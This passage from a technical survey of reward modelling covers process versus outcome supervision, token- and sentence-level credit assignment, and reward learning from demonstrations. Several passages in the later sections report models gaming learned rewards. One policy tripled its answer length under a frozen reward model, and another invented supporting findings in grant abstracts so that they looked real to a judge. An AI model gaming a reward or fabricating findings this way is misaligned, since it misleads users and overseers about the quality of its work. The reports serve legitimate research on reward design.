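Clauses and sentences may still work as units even though they vary in length. A long segment is a problem only because it can accumulate a lot of reward, and a long sentence that makes one claim may accumulate no more than a short one. For text, equalising the number of claims per segment is probably more useful than equalising the number of words.

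### Learning from totals when the data have good coverage

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare a label on every step (process supervision) with one total reward per episode (outcome supervision). Their agent learns only from a fixed set of $n$ episodes produced by an earlier policy, $\pi_{\text{off}}$. They show that, with adequate coverage, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

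The proof uses a simple method. A program looks for a reward function $\hat r$ whose step rewards add up to the observed totals $R$:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode, made up of states $s_h$ and actions $a_h$. The program then fills in the missing step rewards with $\hat r$ and hands the data to any algorithm that needs them. For any policy $\pi$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in its estimated total reward is at most a constant times

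$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions the program considers and $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures coverage.

The fitted reward might be too high at one step and too low at another and still give the right total. Jia and colleagues show that such errors do little harm when many episodes pass through the same states. Suppose some episodes reach a state by a route with an inflated reward, others reach it by a route with the correct reward, and all of them continue in the same ways. An error in the continuation that offset the inflation would make the totals wrong for the other episodes, so the fitted reward could not match all the observed totals. The errors that remain cancel along every common route, and they don't change which policy looks best.

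The coverage term $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the old one did. Suppose an episode has 20 choices between A and B, the state records only how many choices the agent has made, and the old policy chose at random. A new policy that always picks A does so twice as often as the old one at every step, so $C_{\text{sa}}=2$. The same ratio for the full sequence of 20 As is about a million, because the old policy would have produced that sequence only once in about a million episodes. Earlier analyses depended on the ratio for full sequences, so the theorem is a large improvement on them.

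A difference "up to polynomial factors" can still be large in practice. The data requirement in the bound grows with $H^3$, which is 8,000 for 20 steps and 125 million for 500 tokens. This is a worst-case bound, and real tasks may need far less data, but the theorem doesn't establish that a developer could replace step labels with the same number of whole-response labels.

The coverage assumption is also hard to meet for text. If the state is everything written so far, the state after 20 choices includes all 20 of them, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ rises from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of DPO on language models. Guarantees for learning from step labels depend on the same kind of coverage, so this problem doesn't favor step labels. Neither guarantee is much use at the level of tokens unless many different texts count as the same state because they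 make the same points.

Jia and colleagues extend the theorem to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. The bound then contains $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the highest possible total, and this is already about 403 when $V=3$. They describe the exponential as a basic property of that model. Like Du and colleagues' factor, it arises because large score gaps fall on the flat ends of the sigmoid. The two papers' results are therefore more consistent than their abstracts suggest. A whole-response label loses little when it is a numerical total, but it can lose a great deal when a sigmoid compresses that total into a verdict.

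Whole-response labels can be enough even when they take only two values. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) allows outcomes that are either 0 or $H$, as long as their average equals the true total. The chance of the higher label then rises linearly with the total, without flattening at either end. The paper's guarantee again depends on state-action coverage.

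Jia and colleagues also study rollouts, which label a step by how often a model succeeds when it continues from there. They prove that a developer can safely reward a step by the change in the chance of success, but not always by the chance itself. Suppose a solution starts with a 50% chance. Route A's first step raises this to 90%, and its second step leaves it there. Route B's first step lowers it to 40%, and its second raises it to 100%. Adding up the chances after each step gives 1.8 for A and 1.4 for B, so training would favour A, even though B is more likely to succeed. Adding up the changes gives 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B.

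### How far back an outcome label reaches

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. The paper treats factory lines and chains of reasoning alike as a series of steps that ends in success or failure, and asks how many outcomes someone needs to tell whether step $t$ was faulty. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how much a fault changes the state straight after that step, and let $\eta$, between 0 and 1, be the largest share of such a difference that can survive each later step. The number of outcomes must then be at least

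$$n\ge\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a missed fault. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps between the fault and the end.

With $\eta=0.9$ and $\Delta^2=0.1$, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 from the end. Doubling the number of outcomes extends this range by fewer than seven steps, and lowering $\eta$ to 0.7 shortens it to 32. Running several continuations from the same point helps only a little, because their outcomes tend to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, any number of continuations gives no more information than ten independent ones.

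Emadi attributes the conflict with Jia and colleagues to coverage, which in this setting gets exponentially worse as the chain grows. The papers also differ in their goals, since Jia and colleagues want a policy with a high total reward, while Emadi wants to judge a particular step. A fault that is hard to detect from outcomes also has little effect on them. At the edge of the 110-step range, such a fault changes the chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. Leaving it alone makes almost no difference to a developer who cares only about final answers, but one who wants every line of a proof to be right needs another way to find it.

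An early fault can have little visible effect on the outcome for two reasons. Later steps may repair it, in which case it stays harmless. Or later mistakes may ruin most solutions anyway, in which case the early fault will start to matter and become easier to detect once the model makes fewer later mistakes.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* proves that a judge trained on outcomes will pick up information about steps if the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome and the judge predicts outcomes well. The guarantee weakens when a solution can succeed despite bad steps.

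Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, finds a milder penalty for having only outcome labels. For a non-redundant chain of $n$ steps, the advantage of step labels grows as $n/\log n$, which is a factor of about 6.7 for 20 steps. This gap is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem, which allows polynomial differences.

| Result | Whole-response label | Task | Main assumption | Cost of having no finer labels |
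|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Numerical total | Find a good policy by trial | Step rewards add up | Almost none |
| Du and colleagues | Thumbs up or down | Find a good policy by trial | A sigmoid turns totals into labels | Exponential in $Hr_{\max}$ |
| Jia and colleagues | Numerical total | Find a good policy from fixed data | The data cover the states and actions that matter | At most polynomial in $H$ |
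| Emadi | Success or failure | Judge one step | Every later step blurs the evidence | Exponential in the distance from the end |

Where outcomes can't provide enough evidence about intermediate steps, Emadi recommends checking those steps at intervals. Equal spacing is best if every step degrades the evidence equally, which resembles Liu and colleagues' result. If some steps degrade it more than others, the checks should be closer together around those steps. Liu and colleagues' analysis doesn't include this reason for using unequal segments.

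### Token and sentence rewards without new labels

Even if whole-response labels contain enough information, training still has to work out which parts of a response earned its label. Several methods do this by turning rankings into rewards for tokens or sentences. They require no extra annotation time, but they can't add human judgement that the rankings lack.

A reward model is usually a transformer, a network that builds its output at each position from a mix of earlier positions, weighted by what is called attention. Attention-based credit (ABC), which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, divides a response's score among its tokens in proportion to the attention they receive. It needs no further training. But attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign. If an answer scores 0.4 and half the attention falls on its one false sentence, that sentence gets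 +0.2, more than any other. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also object that attention may not reflect how much a token contributed to the score.

**DPO.** Direct preference optimization produces token rewards as a by-product. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the DPO reward splits into one term per token:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

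A token gets a positive reward if DPO made it more likely and a negative one if DPO made it less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, a token whose probability has halved gets −0.07. Unlike ABC, the method can therefore penalise one sentence in a good answer. It is weaker at judging complete responses. When Nikulkov trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on the same preference data, the DPO version picked the better response 84.4% of the time and an ordinary reward model 92.6%.

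**Sentence scores.** In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that single tokens mean too little to score. Their model scores the text up to the end of each sentence, and each sentence's reward is the change in score it causes. Wu and colleagues rewarded falls in toxicity the same way. If the scores after the six sentences about the Moon were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, the false fifth sentence would get −0.7 and each of the others +0.2.

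To learn the sentence rewards from rankings, the model has to combine them into one score for the response. It learns a weight for each sentence, uses the weighted sum as the score and trains on the usual pairwise loss. Without the weights, the changes would add up to only the final score, as in an ordinary reward model. With the same training data, the model beat an ordinary reward model by 2.7 points on RewardBench.

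The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judge the answers. The second column shows the results corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Sentence rewards, compared with | Win rate | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary reward model | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| A token-level reward model | 53.4% | 62.8% |
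| The same sentence model, one reward at the end | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| An ordinary reward model, applied sentence by sentence | 76.5% | 59.5% |

Much of the lead over the ordinary reward model disappears after the adjustment. The third row is the best test of where to put the reward because both versions use the same reward model. It shows a small advantage for rewarding each sentence. The last row shows that a developer can't simply run an ordinary reward model on unfinished answers, because it is trained to score only complete ones.

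**Temporally coherent scores.** Nikulkov's method fixes that problem by adding two penalties to the pairwise loss. With $r_k$ as the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ as the final score, they are

$$\sum_{k<K}(r_k-r_K)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k\ge1}(r_{k-1}-r_k)^2$$

The first pulls every intermediate score towards the final one, and the second discourages jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. In both, training adjusts only the earlier score and treats the later one as a fixed target. The model computes each intermediate score without access to the rest of the response, so its best prediction after each token is the average final score of responses that begin the same way. The reward for a token is the change in that prediction.

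When the models scored only the first half of each response, the penalties raised their accuracy at picking the better one from 51.1% to 84.7% for the Llama model and from 60.1% to 88.9% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on complete responses hardly changed. In one example, a response listing the Fibonacci numbers had 10 instead of 8. The score fell sharply at that token and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed.

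These scores are forecasts of how the whole response will turn out, which is what the value network in PPO produces. Nikulkov used one model both to score responses and to make these forecasts, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19% without making the trained language model worse. Because the scores are forecasts rather than judgements of the text so far, a true sentence can lower the score if answers that start that way usually go wrong.

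Nikulkov also compared derived rewards on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The 8-billion-parameter models in the table learned only from whole-solution labels.

| Source of the step scores | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Attention-based credit, 8 billion parameters | 24.7 |
| Token rewards from DPO, 8 billion | 43.2 |
| Temporally coherent scores, 8 billion | 44.9 |
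| Model trained on step labels, 72 billion | 78.3 |

The last model is nine times as large, so comparing against it exaggerates the value of step labels. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K's human step labels is closer in size and scored 56.5 on the same test. It started from a different base model, so even that gap of about 12 points may not come entirely from the labels.

**Sentences, then tokens.** Chen and colleagues argue that very fine rewards can make training worse. A ranking is a noisy judgement of a whole response, and splitting it among hundreds of tokens can amplify the noise. Their method leaves the reward model unchanged and works in two stages:

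1. A program replaces each sentence with several alternatives and records how the score of the response changes. From this it estimates each sentence's influence and divides the score among the sentences, using a bargaining formula that stops any sentence's share from falling to almost nothing.
2. A small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens. It learns to do this during reinforcement learning.

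The shares are all positive, so the method has the same limitation as ABC. It can give a false sentence a smaller share of a good score, but it can't penalize that sentence while rewarding the rest.

The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B on a public set of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results. The two-stage method won about 53% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and lost 36.5%. Against ABC, it won 51.5% and lost 38.0%. In stress tests with high learning rates, training with token rewards alone was more likely to become unstable early than training with sentence rewards alone.

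It is less clear which stage improves the answers more. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method beat the sentence-only version by 19 points and the token-only version by 7, which suggests that the token stage contributed more. With a reward model as the judge, the margins were 5 and 9 points, which suggests that the sentence stage did.

None of the main experiments in these three papers compares the derived rewards with passages that people had marked. Qiu and colleagues show the sentence scores for one answer about dropping out of college, Chen and colleagues have models judge the finished answers, and ProcessBench covers steps in mathematics, not spans of prose. QA-Feedback and the WMT translation data already contain human marks, so researchers could check how often the lowest rewards fall inside the marked passages without collecting new annotations. Better training results don't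 show that the rewards fall on the right words, because spreading a reward over a response may make PPO more stable even when it falls on the wrong ones.

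## Learning a reward model from demonstrations

A demonstration gives one good answer but nothing to compare it with. If an annotator writes answer D to the question about the Moon's phases, D should get a high score. But a reward model could fit this demonstration by giving every answer the same high score. The pairwise loss can't prevent this without a rejected response.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. For language models, researchers usually assume that the demonstrator's answer is better than anything the model in training currently writes. They can then sample as many answers as they need from that model and use them as the rejected responses, without anyone reading them.

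### Sampling, scoring and updating

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, look for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations as likely as possible:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \pi_r(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)}$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the set of demonstrations, and $\pi_r$ is the policy that earns the most reward after the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The gradient has two parts:

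$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_r}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y')\big]$$

The first part raises the scores of the demonstrations, and the second lowers the scores of the model's own answers. Training repeats three steps:

1. The current model answers the prompts that have demonstrations.
2. The reward model learns to score the demonstrations higher and those answers lower.
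3. Reinforcement learning updates the language model with the new rewards.

Suppose the model has only three possible answers to the Moon question, and the reward model stores a score for each, starting at zero. With one demonstration and a step size of 1, the score of the demonstrator's answer rises by 1 minus that answer's current probability, and the score of each other answer falls by that answer's current probability.

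| Answer | Probability at the start | Score after one update | New probability | Score after two updates | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator's | 0.10 | +0.90 | 0.31 | +1.59 | 0.56 |
| "The Earth's shadow causes them" | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.41 | −1.01 | 0.25 |
| "They change every month" | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.28 | −0.58 | 0.19 |

The first update multiplies each starting probability by $e$ to the power of its score, which gives 0.25, 0.33 and 0.22. It then divides these by their sum so that they add up to 1. The second update is smaller because the model already gives the demonstrator's answer more often.

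The false answer loses the most because the model writes it most often, not because anyone judged it false. The third answer, which is true but vague, also loses. A correct answer in different words would lose at first too, unless the reward model had learned from other prompts what correct answers have in common.

A real model has too many possible answers for this calculation, so Zeng and colleagues pair each demonstration with a newly sampled answer. They train the reward model on these pairs with InstructGPT's pairwise loss, treating the demonstration as the chosen response.

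### The difference from supervised fine-tuning

SFT produces no reward model, so the developer can't use the fine-tuned model to score a new answer, choose the best of several samples, or run reinforcement learning on prompts that have no demonstrations.

In the three-answer example, SFT and IRL would both eventually put all the probability on the demonstrator's answer. A reward with a separate score for every answer can describe any policy, so it adds nothing to imitation. IRL can do better than SFT only if the reward model generalises, so that learning from one demonstration helps it score answers to other prompts.

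SFT and IRL also train on different text. SFT teaches the model to continue the demonstrator's words, but in use the model has to continue its own. After an early mistake, its text may no longer resemble any demonstration, which makes further mistakes more likely. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in the worst case, the losses from pure imitation can grow with the square of the length of the output, so doubling the length can quadruple them. IRL reduces this risk by training on text the model has written.

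### Learning who wrote a text

A reward model trained to separate demonstrations from a model's samples may learn the wrong difference. If the demonstrator often begins with "Certainly" and the model never does, the reward model can use that word to tell the two apart without learning anything about quality.

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, made this problem the centre of their method. Their reward model is a classifier that estimates the probability $D$ that a response came from the positive set, and the reward is

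$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{D(x,y)}{1-D(x,y)}$$

A response with a 90% chance of being positive scores 2.2, and one with a 50% chance scores 0. They compared three ways of choosing the examples with ordinary human comparisons.

| Positive examples | Negative examples | Risk of learning who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Starting model's answers | High |
| Demonstrations | SFT model's answers | Higher, because the answers differ less in quality |
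| SFT model's answers | Starting model's answers | Low |
| Responses people preferred | Responses people rejected | None, because one model wrote both |

They recommend the third choice, which leaves the demonstrations out of the classifier's training data. The developer first fine-tunes the model on the demonstrations, then trains the classifier to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. Both sets of answers come from versions of the same model, so they share most of its habits. This probably makes the classifier less likely to reward mannerisms, but doesn't remove the problem, because fine-tuning also copies the demonstrator's mannerisms. If the fine-tuned model begins its answers with "Certainly", the classifier can still reward the word.

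GPT-4, rather than people, wrote the demonstrations by answering prompts from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. This produced 42,700 demonstrations for helpfulness and 25,600 for harmlessness, after GPT-4's content filter blocked many of the harmful requests. The models trained were the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness and the much older GPT-2 for harmlessness.

Sun and van der Schaar tested each reward model by having it choose among several answers from the SFT model. On scores from other public reward models, the third choice of examples did best. GPT-4 then compared its selections with two alternatives:

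| Answers chosen by the demonstration-trained model, compared with | Task | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The SFT model without selection | Harmlessness | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| The SFT model without selection | Helpfulness | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Answers chosen by a model trained on human comparisons | Harmlessness | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Answers chosen by a model trained on human comparisons | Helpfulness | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

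Training on the demonstrations gave better results for harmlessness than training on the human comparisons, and slightly worse results for helpfulness. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. The human comparisons were also between answers from an earlier model that was probably weaker than GPT-4. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a lot from a strong model's answers, but not that people should write demonstrations instead of comparing responses.

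The researchers also didn't train a language model on these rewards, because they wanted to avoid the cost and instability of updating the classifier and the model in turn. The classifier only had to rank answers from a model like the one whose answers it had learned from.

### Scores on a reward benchmark

Zeng and colleagues did run the full loop. Their main experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and used UltraChat, a set of conversations generated with ChatGPT, as demonstrations. They compared their method with SPIN, an earlier method that also pairs demonstrations with the model's own answers but trains directly with DPO, without a separate reward model.

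Their paper has no reward model trained on comparisons, but another by an overlapping team does. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trains one from the same Mistral model and tests it on the same benchmark, RewardBench, where random guessing would score about 50%.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
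|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.3 | 50.1 | 62.2 | 74.1 | 55.9 |
| SPIN, demonstrations only | 22.4 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| Zeng and colleagues, demonstrations only | 79.6 | 62.7 | 48.9 | 87.9 | 69.8 |
| Li and colleagues, comparisons only | 95.1 | 56.6 | 63.7 | 69.2 | 71.2 |
| Li and colleagues, demonstrations and comparisons | 94.4 | 55.4 | 64.0 | 76.8 | 72.6 |

The reward models trained on demonstrations and on comparisons have average scores only 1.4 points apart, but the one trained on demonstrations did much better on reasoning and much worse on ordinary chat. Its safety score was no better than guessing and 13 points below the starting model's.

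Li and colleagues suggest that this weakness arises because demonstrations alone can't convey precise preferences, especially about safety, where the line between what is allowed and what isn't has to be exact. Demonstrations show permitted behavior, and the examples of what to avoid come from the language model's own samples. If the language model rarely writes anything dangerous, the reward model gets few examples near the line. A set of helpful conversations may also contain few refusals.

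These scores come from separate papers with different training details, so small differences mean little. Neither side used human judgements, as the comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset that language models labelled.

After two rounds of the loop, the language model had also improved from 5.37 to 6.60 on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10. SPIN reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after the second.

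In a smaller experiment on summarising Reddit posts, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 10,000 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. After SFT, the small model's summaries beat the large model's 24% of the time, and IRL raised this to 33%. The large model had learned from human preferences through RLHF, so the small model learned from them indirectly, although the paper's subtitle describes alignment "without explicit human preferences".

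### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons together

Most developers have both demonstrations and comparisons. The standard pipeline uses the demonstrations for SFT and then trains the reward model on the comparisons alone. Li and colleagues instead train one reward model on both. In each round, it learns to score the demonstrations above the language model's latest samples and the preferred responses above the rejected ones. A weight sets how much the demonstrations count.

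An example with only two possible answers, both equally good, shows the advantage of joint training. Among 100 demonstrations, 50 give each answer. Among ten comparisons, six favour the first answer and four the second, by chance. The ideal model would give each answer half the time. SFT achieves this, but the reward model then learns from the ten comparisons that the first answer is better, and reinforcement learning raises that answer's share to 60%. Joint training pools the 110 demonstrations and comparisons, so the first answer's share is 56/110, or about 51%.

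The standard pipeline fails in the same way when the quantities are reversed. If six of ten demonstrations give the first answer and 100 comparisons split evenly, SFT produces a 60% share for that answer, and training against the reward model doesn't change it because both answers receive the same reward. Joint training again gives 51%.

The example makes the standard pipeline look somewhat worse than it has to be. It fixes the strength of the KL penalty, whereas a developer with only ten comparisons could strengthen it to reduce their effect. It also gives one demonstration the same weight as one comparison, and assumes that the people who write answers and the people who compare them have the same preferences.

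In experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues used 10,000 demonstrations and varied the number of comparisons. A separate reward model scored the results.

| Comparisons | Standard RLHF | Joint training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.71 | 1.17 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 1.19 | 0.29 |

The smaller advantage with 10,000 comparisons fits the theory, since demonstrations should matter most when comparisons are scarce. But the demonstrations were responses that people had preferred in a comparison dataset, not responses written as demonstrations. Adding them to comparisons raised the average RewardBench score by only 1.5 points, and all of the gain came from the reasoning category.

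### A few demonstrations from one person

When someone wants a model to write like them, the aim is for the reward model to distinguish their writing from the model's. A reward that favours their habits is then useful even if it doesn't measure general quality.

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, designed a method called DITTO for this case, using fewer than ten demonstrations. The model first goes through a short round of SFT on them. It then writes several answers to each prompt, and the method assumes this ranking:

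$$\text{user's text}\succeq\text{latest samples}\succeq\text{earlier samples}\succeq\text{first samples}$$

DPO trains the model on pairs from the ranking, and the cycle repeats with new samples. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare the user's text with the latest samples, 20% compare it with earlier samples, and 10% compare later samples with earlier ones. The last group relies on the model improving every round, which usually happened but isn't guaranteed. With ten samples per prompt and four rounds, seven demonstrations produce 280 pairs that each match a user's text with a model's sample, without further work from the user.

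DITTO uses direct preference optimization (DPO), so it does not train a separate reward model. Shaikh and colleagues derive the method from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) by substituting DPO's expression for the reward into the IRL objective.

DITTO was tested on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors, with seven texts from each for training. GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts was closer to the author's real writing. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with the other methods on average, about 12 points more than SFT. It also did better than GPT-4 prompted with the same texts.

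Sixteen people then tried it on their own emails. Each wrote two emails for each of two tasks, then judged emails generated for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| SFT on the same emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the user had refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with a plain request | 27.3% |

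Many participants were PhD students used to prompting models, so the refined prompts were a serious alternative. The emails were often corrections rather than demonstrations from scratch, because participants could start from a GPT-4 draft. They typically changed nearly half of the draft.

Repeated sampling improved DITTO's results. In tests on the emails and blog posts, its win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the model wrote all its samples at the start. Removing the pairs with earlier samples lowered the win rate to 63.6%, while removing the pairs that compared two of the model's own versions lowered it only to 68.1%.

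Shaikh and colleagues also compared demonstrations with pairwise labels from an individual user, and concluded that the user needed to supply only about a tenth as many demonstrations as labels. This is plausible for personal style. A pairwise label only records which of two model-written texts the user prefers, so if neither sounds like the user, it gives little information about what would. But the comparison is by number of examples, not time, and writing an email takes longer than choosing between two. The result also comes from a setting where the user's own text is correct by definition, which isn't true of a request for medical advice, where the user's own answer may be no better than the model's.

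### Keeping the reward up to date

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) shows how a fixed reward model can fail once a language model trains against it. The paper's reward model, PARED, scores a response using only eight features, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is. The reward is a simple formula over these features, so a developer can see what it favours. The demonstrations were 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for either adults or children.

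The first fitted reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores. When the researchers froze it and used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after SFT, the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end of training, the reward model scored a randomly chosen Qwen answer above a randomly chosen demonstration about 92% of the time.

Refitting the reward against recent answers stopped this, and the average answer stayed near 650 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Qwen model:

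| Training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% |
| SFT, then DPO with demonstrations as chosen | 82.0% |
| SFT, then PARED with a frozen reward | 58.1% |
| SFT, then PARED with a refitted reward | 85.8% |
| SFT, then PARED with a frozen reward that ignores length | 83.7% |

Removing length from the features worked almost as well as refitting, but a developer has to know which feature to remove. PARED's lead over DPO is within the margin of error. The method did less well on a Gemma model, where PARED after SFT won 61.8% of comparisons, while training on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, with no reward learned from demonstrations, won 75.9%.

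### Matching a program that checks the answers

The strongest result so far comes from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, October 2026). Its method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), trains a language model as a judge that estimates the probability that an answer came from a reference set rather than from the model in training. That probability is the only reward. The judge sees the final answer but not the reasoning, so the model has to work out how to reach good answers.

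To measure how good the learned reward was, they used three tasks where a program can check the answers, and hid the checker from RAL. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, writing an arithmetic expression in a small Python file to reach a target number (Countdown-Code), and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

| Task | Trained with the checker | RAL, best judge | SFT on the same answers |
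|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 93.8% | 94.9% | 0.5% |
| Countdown-Code | 85.8% | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| Molecular formulas | 67.9% | 81.6% | 94.5% |

RAL matched the checker on the first two tasks and beat it on the third. One reason may be that the checker only marks answers right or wrong. If all of the model's attempts at a problem are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The judge can still score some wrong answers higher than others, and it tended to give higher scores to those closer to the right answer.

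SFT's very low score on multiplication is due more to the lack of reasoning than to differences in reward. The reference answers contain only the product, so SFT teaches the model to state it without working it out, whereas RAL lets the model reason first. SFT was still the best method by 13 points on the molecular formulas, which the model seems able to learn without much reasoning.

Bou and colleagues expected the judge to rely first on superficial differences, such as format and length, and then to find deeper ones once the model had copied these. This requires a capable judge. On Countdown-Code, training with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge brought the model to only 71.8%, compared with 87.8% with a 32-billion-parameter judge. The judge also has to keep learning. When the researchers used a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 to reward realistic research abstracts, 125 of the last 128 they sampled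 were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, even though they had told Haiku that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical and had shown it a real one beside each generated one.

The hardest task, which had no checker, required the model to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title. People with a biomedical PhD, or working towards one, then compared a real and a generated abstract and tried to pick the generated one.

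| Abstracts written by | How often experts picked the wrong one |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B after RAL | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% |

A score of 50% would mean the experts were guessing. RAL's lead over the three larger companies' models is clear, but its lead over the untrained Qwen model could be due to chance, since its own score has a 9-point margin of error. Five language models were harder to fool than the experts, picking the wrong abstract 35% of the time after RAL and at most 4% of the time for every other version, including the untrained one.

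This test measures how closely the abstracts resemble real ones, not how good they are. As training went on, the abstracts began to describe preliminary findings that supported their hypotheses, as real proposals do. But the model was given only a title, so it must have made the findings up. A reader who knew this would probably have marked them as false. The judge had no access to the facts, and it rewarded whatever made an abstract look real. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge.

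### How reliable demonstrations are

Sun and van der Schaar argue that demonstrations always have higher quality and less noise than preference data. Their experiments can't support this claim for human demonstrations, because GPT-4 wrote the ones they used. Most of this research has the same limitation. Only DITTO and the tests with scientific abstracts used text written by people, and neither had annotators write general answers for a developer, as InstructGPT's contractors did.

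Noise in demonstrations is also harder to measure. A developer can count how often two annotators agree when they rank the same pairs, but two annotators who answer the same question will almost never write the same text, even if both answers are excellent. The developer can't calculate kappa on the texts themselves, so they have to pay other people to rate them.

**Writer skill.** IRL treats every demonstration as better than the model's answer, so the label is wrong when the writer does worse than the model. If a contractor writes the better answer on 80% of prompts, 20% of the pairs are mislabeled. In Wu's experiment with swapped labels, a smaller share of errors halved a small reward model's score gap. Wu swapped labels at random, whereas a contractor's failures would cluster on the hardest prompts, where good examples would help the reward model most. The share of wrong labels would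 also grow as training improved the model's answers.

Using several demonstrators may help if they make different mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) develops a method for learning from a mixed group of imperfect demonstrators, but warns that the learned reward can still inherit biases and systematic errors from the demonstrations. If every writer shares the misconception about the Earth's shadow, drawing more samples from the model will not expose it.

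**Style.** InstructGPT's contractors mostly wrote short answers. A reward model trained to compare these with a current model's much longer answers would probably first learn to prefer short ones. Differences in style between writers can also cause problems. According to Sun and van der Schaar's analysis, SFT tends to cover all the styles in the data, while training against a classifier tends to settle on one. If half the writers are brief and half are chatty, SFT produces some of each, but the classifier method may drop one group's style. Wiliński and colleagues avoided this by training separate rewards for adults and children, which requires knowing the audience for each demonstration.

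**People can judge the results of some tasks they can't perform.** For example, a reader can say which of two poems is better without being able to write either. Comparisons still help with such tasks, but demonstrations help only if someone more skilled can supply them. Bou and colleagues observe that in many fields good answers are easier to collect than to score. This is compatible with the first point because the answers may already exist. Scientists had written the grant abstracts for their own purposes, and the researchers only had to download them. Collecting answers this way isn't possible for a task that nobody has done well yet.

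## Six kinds of feedback compared in simulated control tasks

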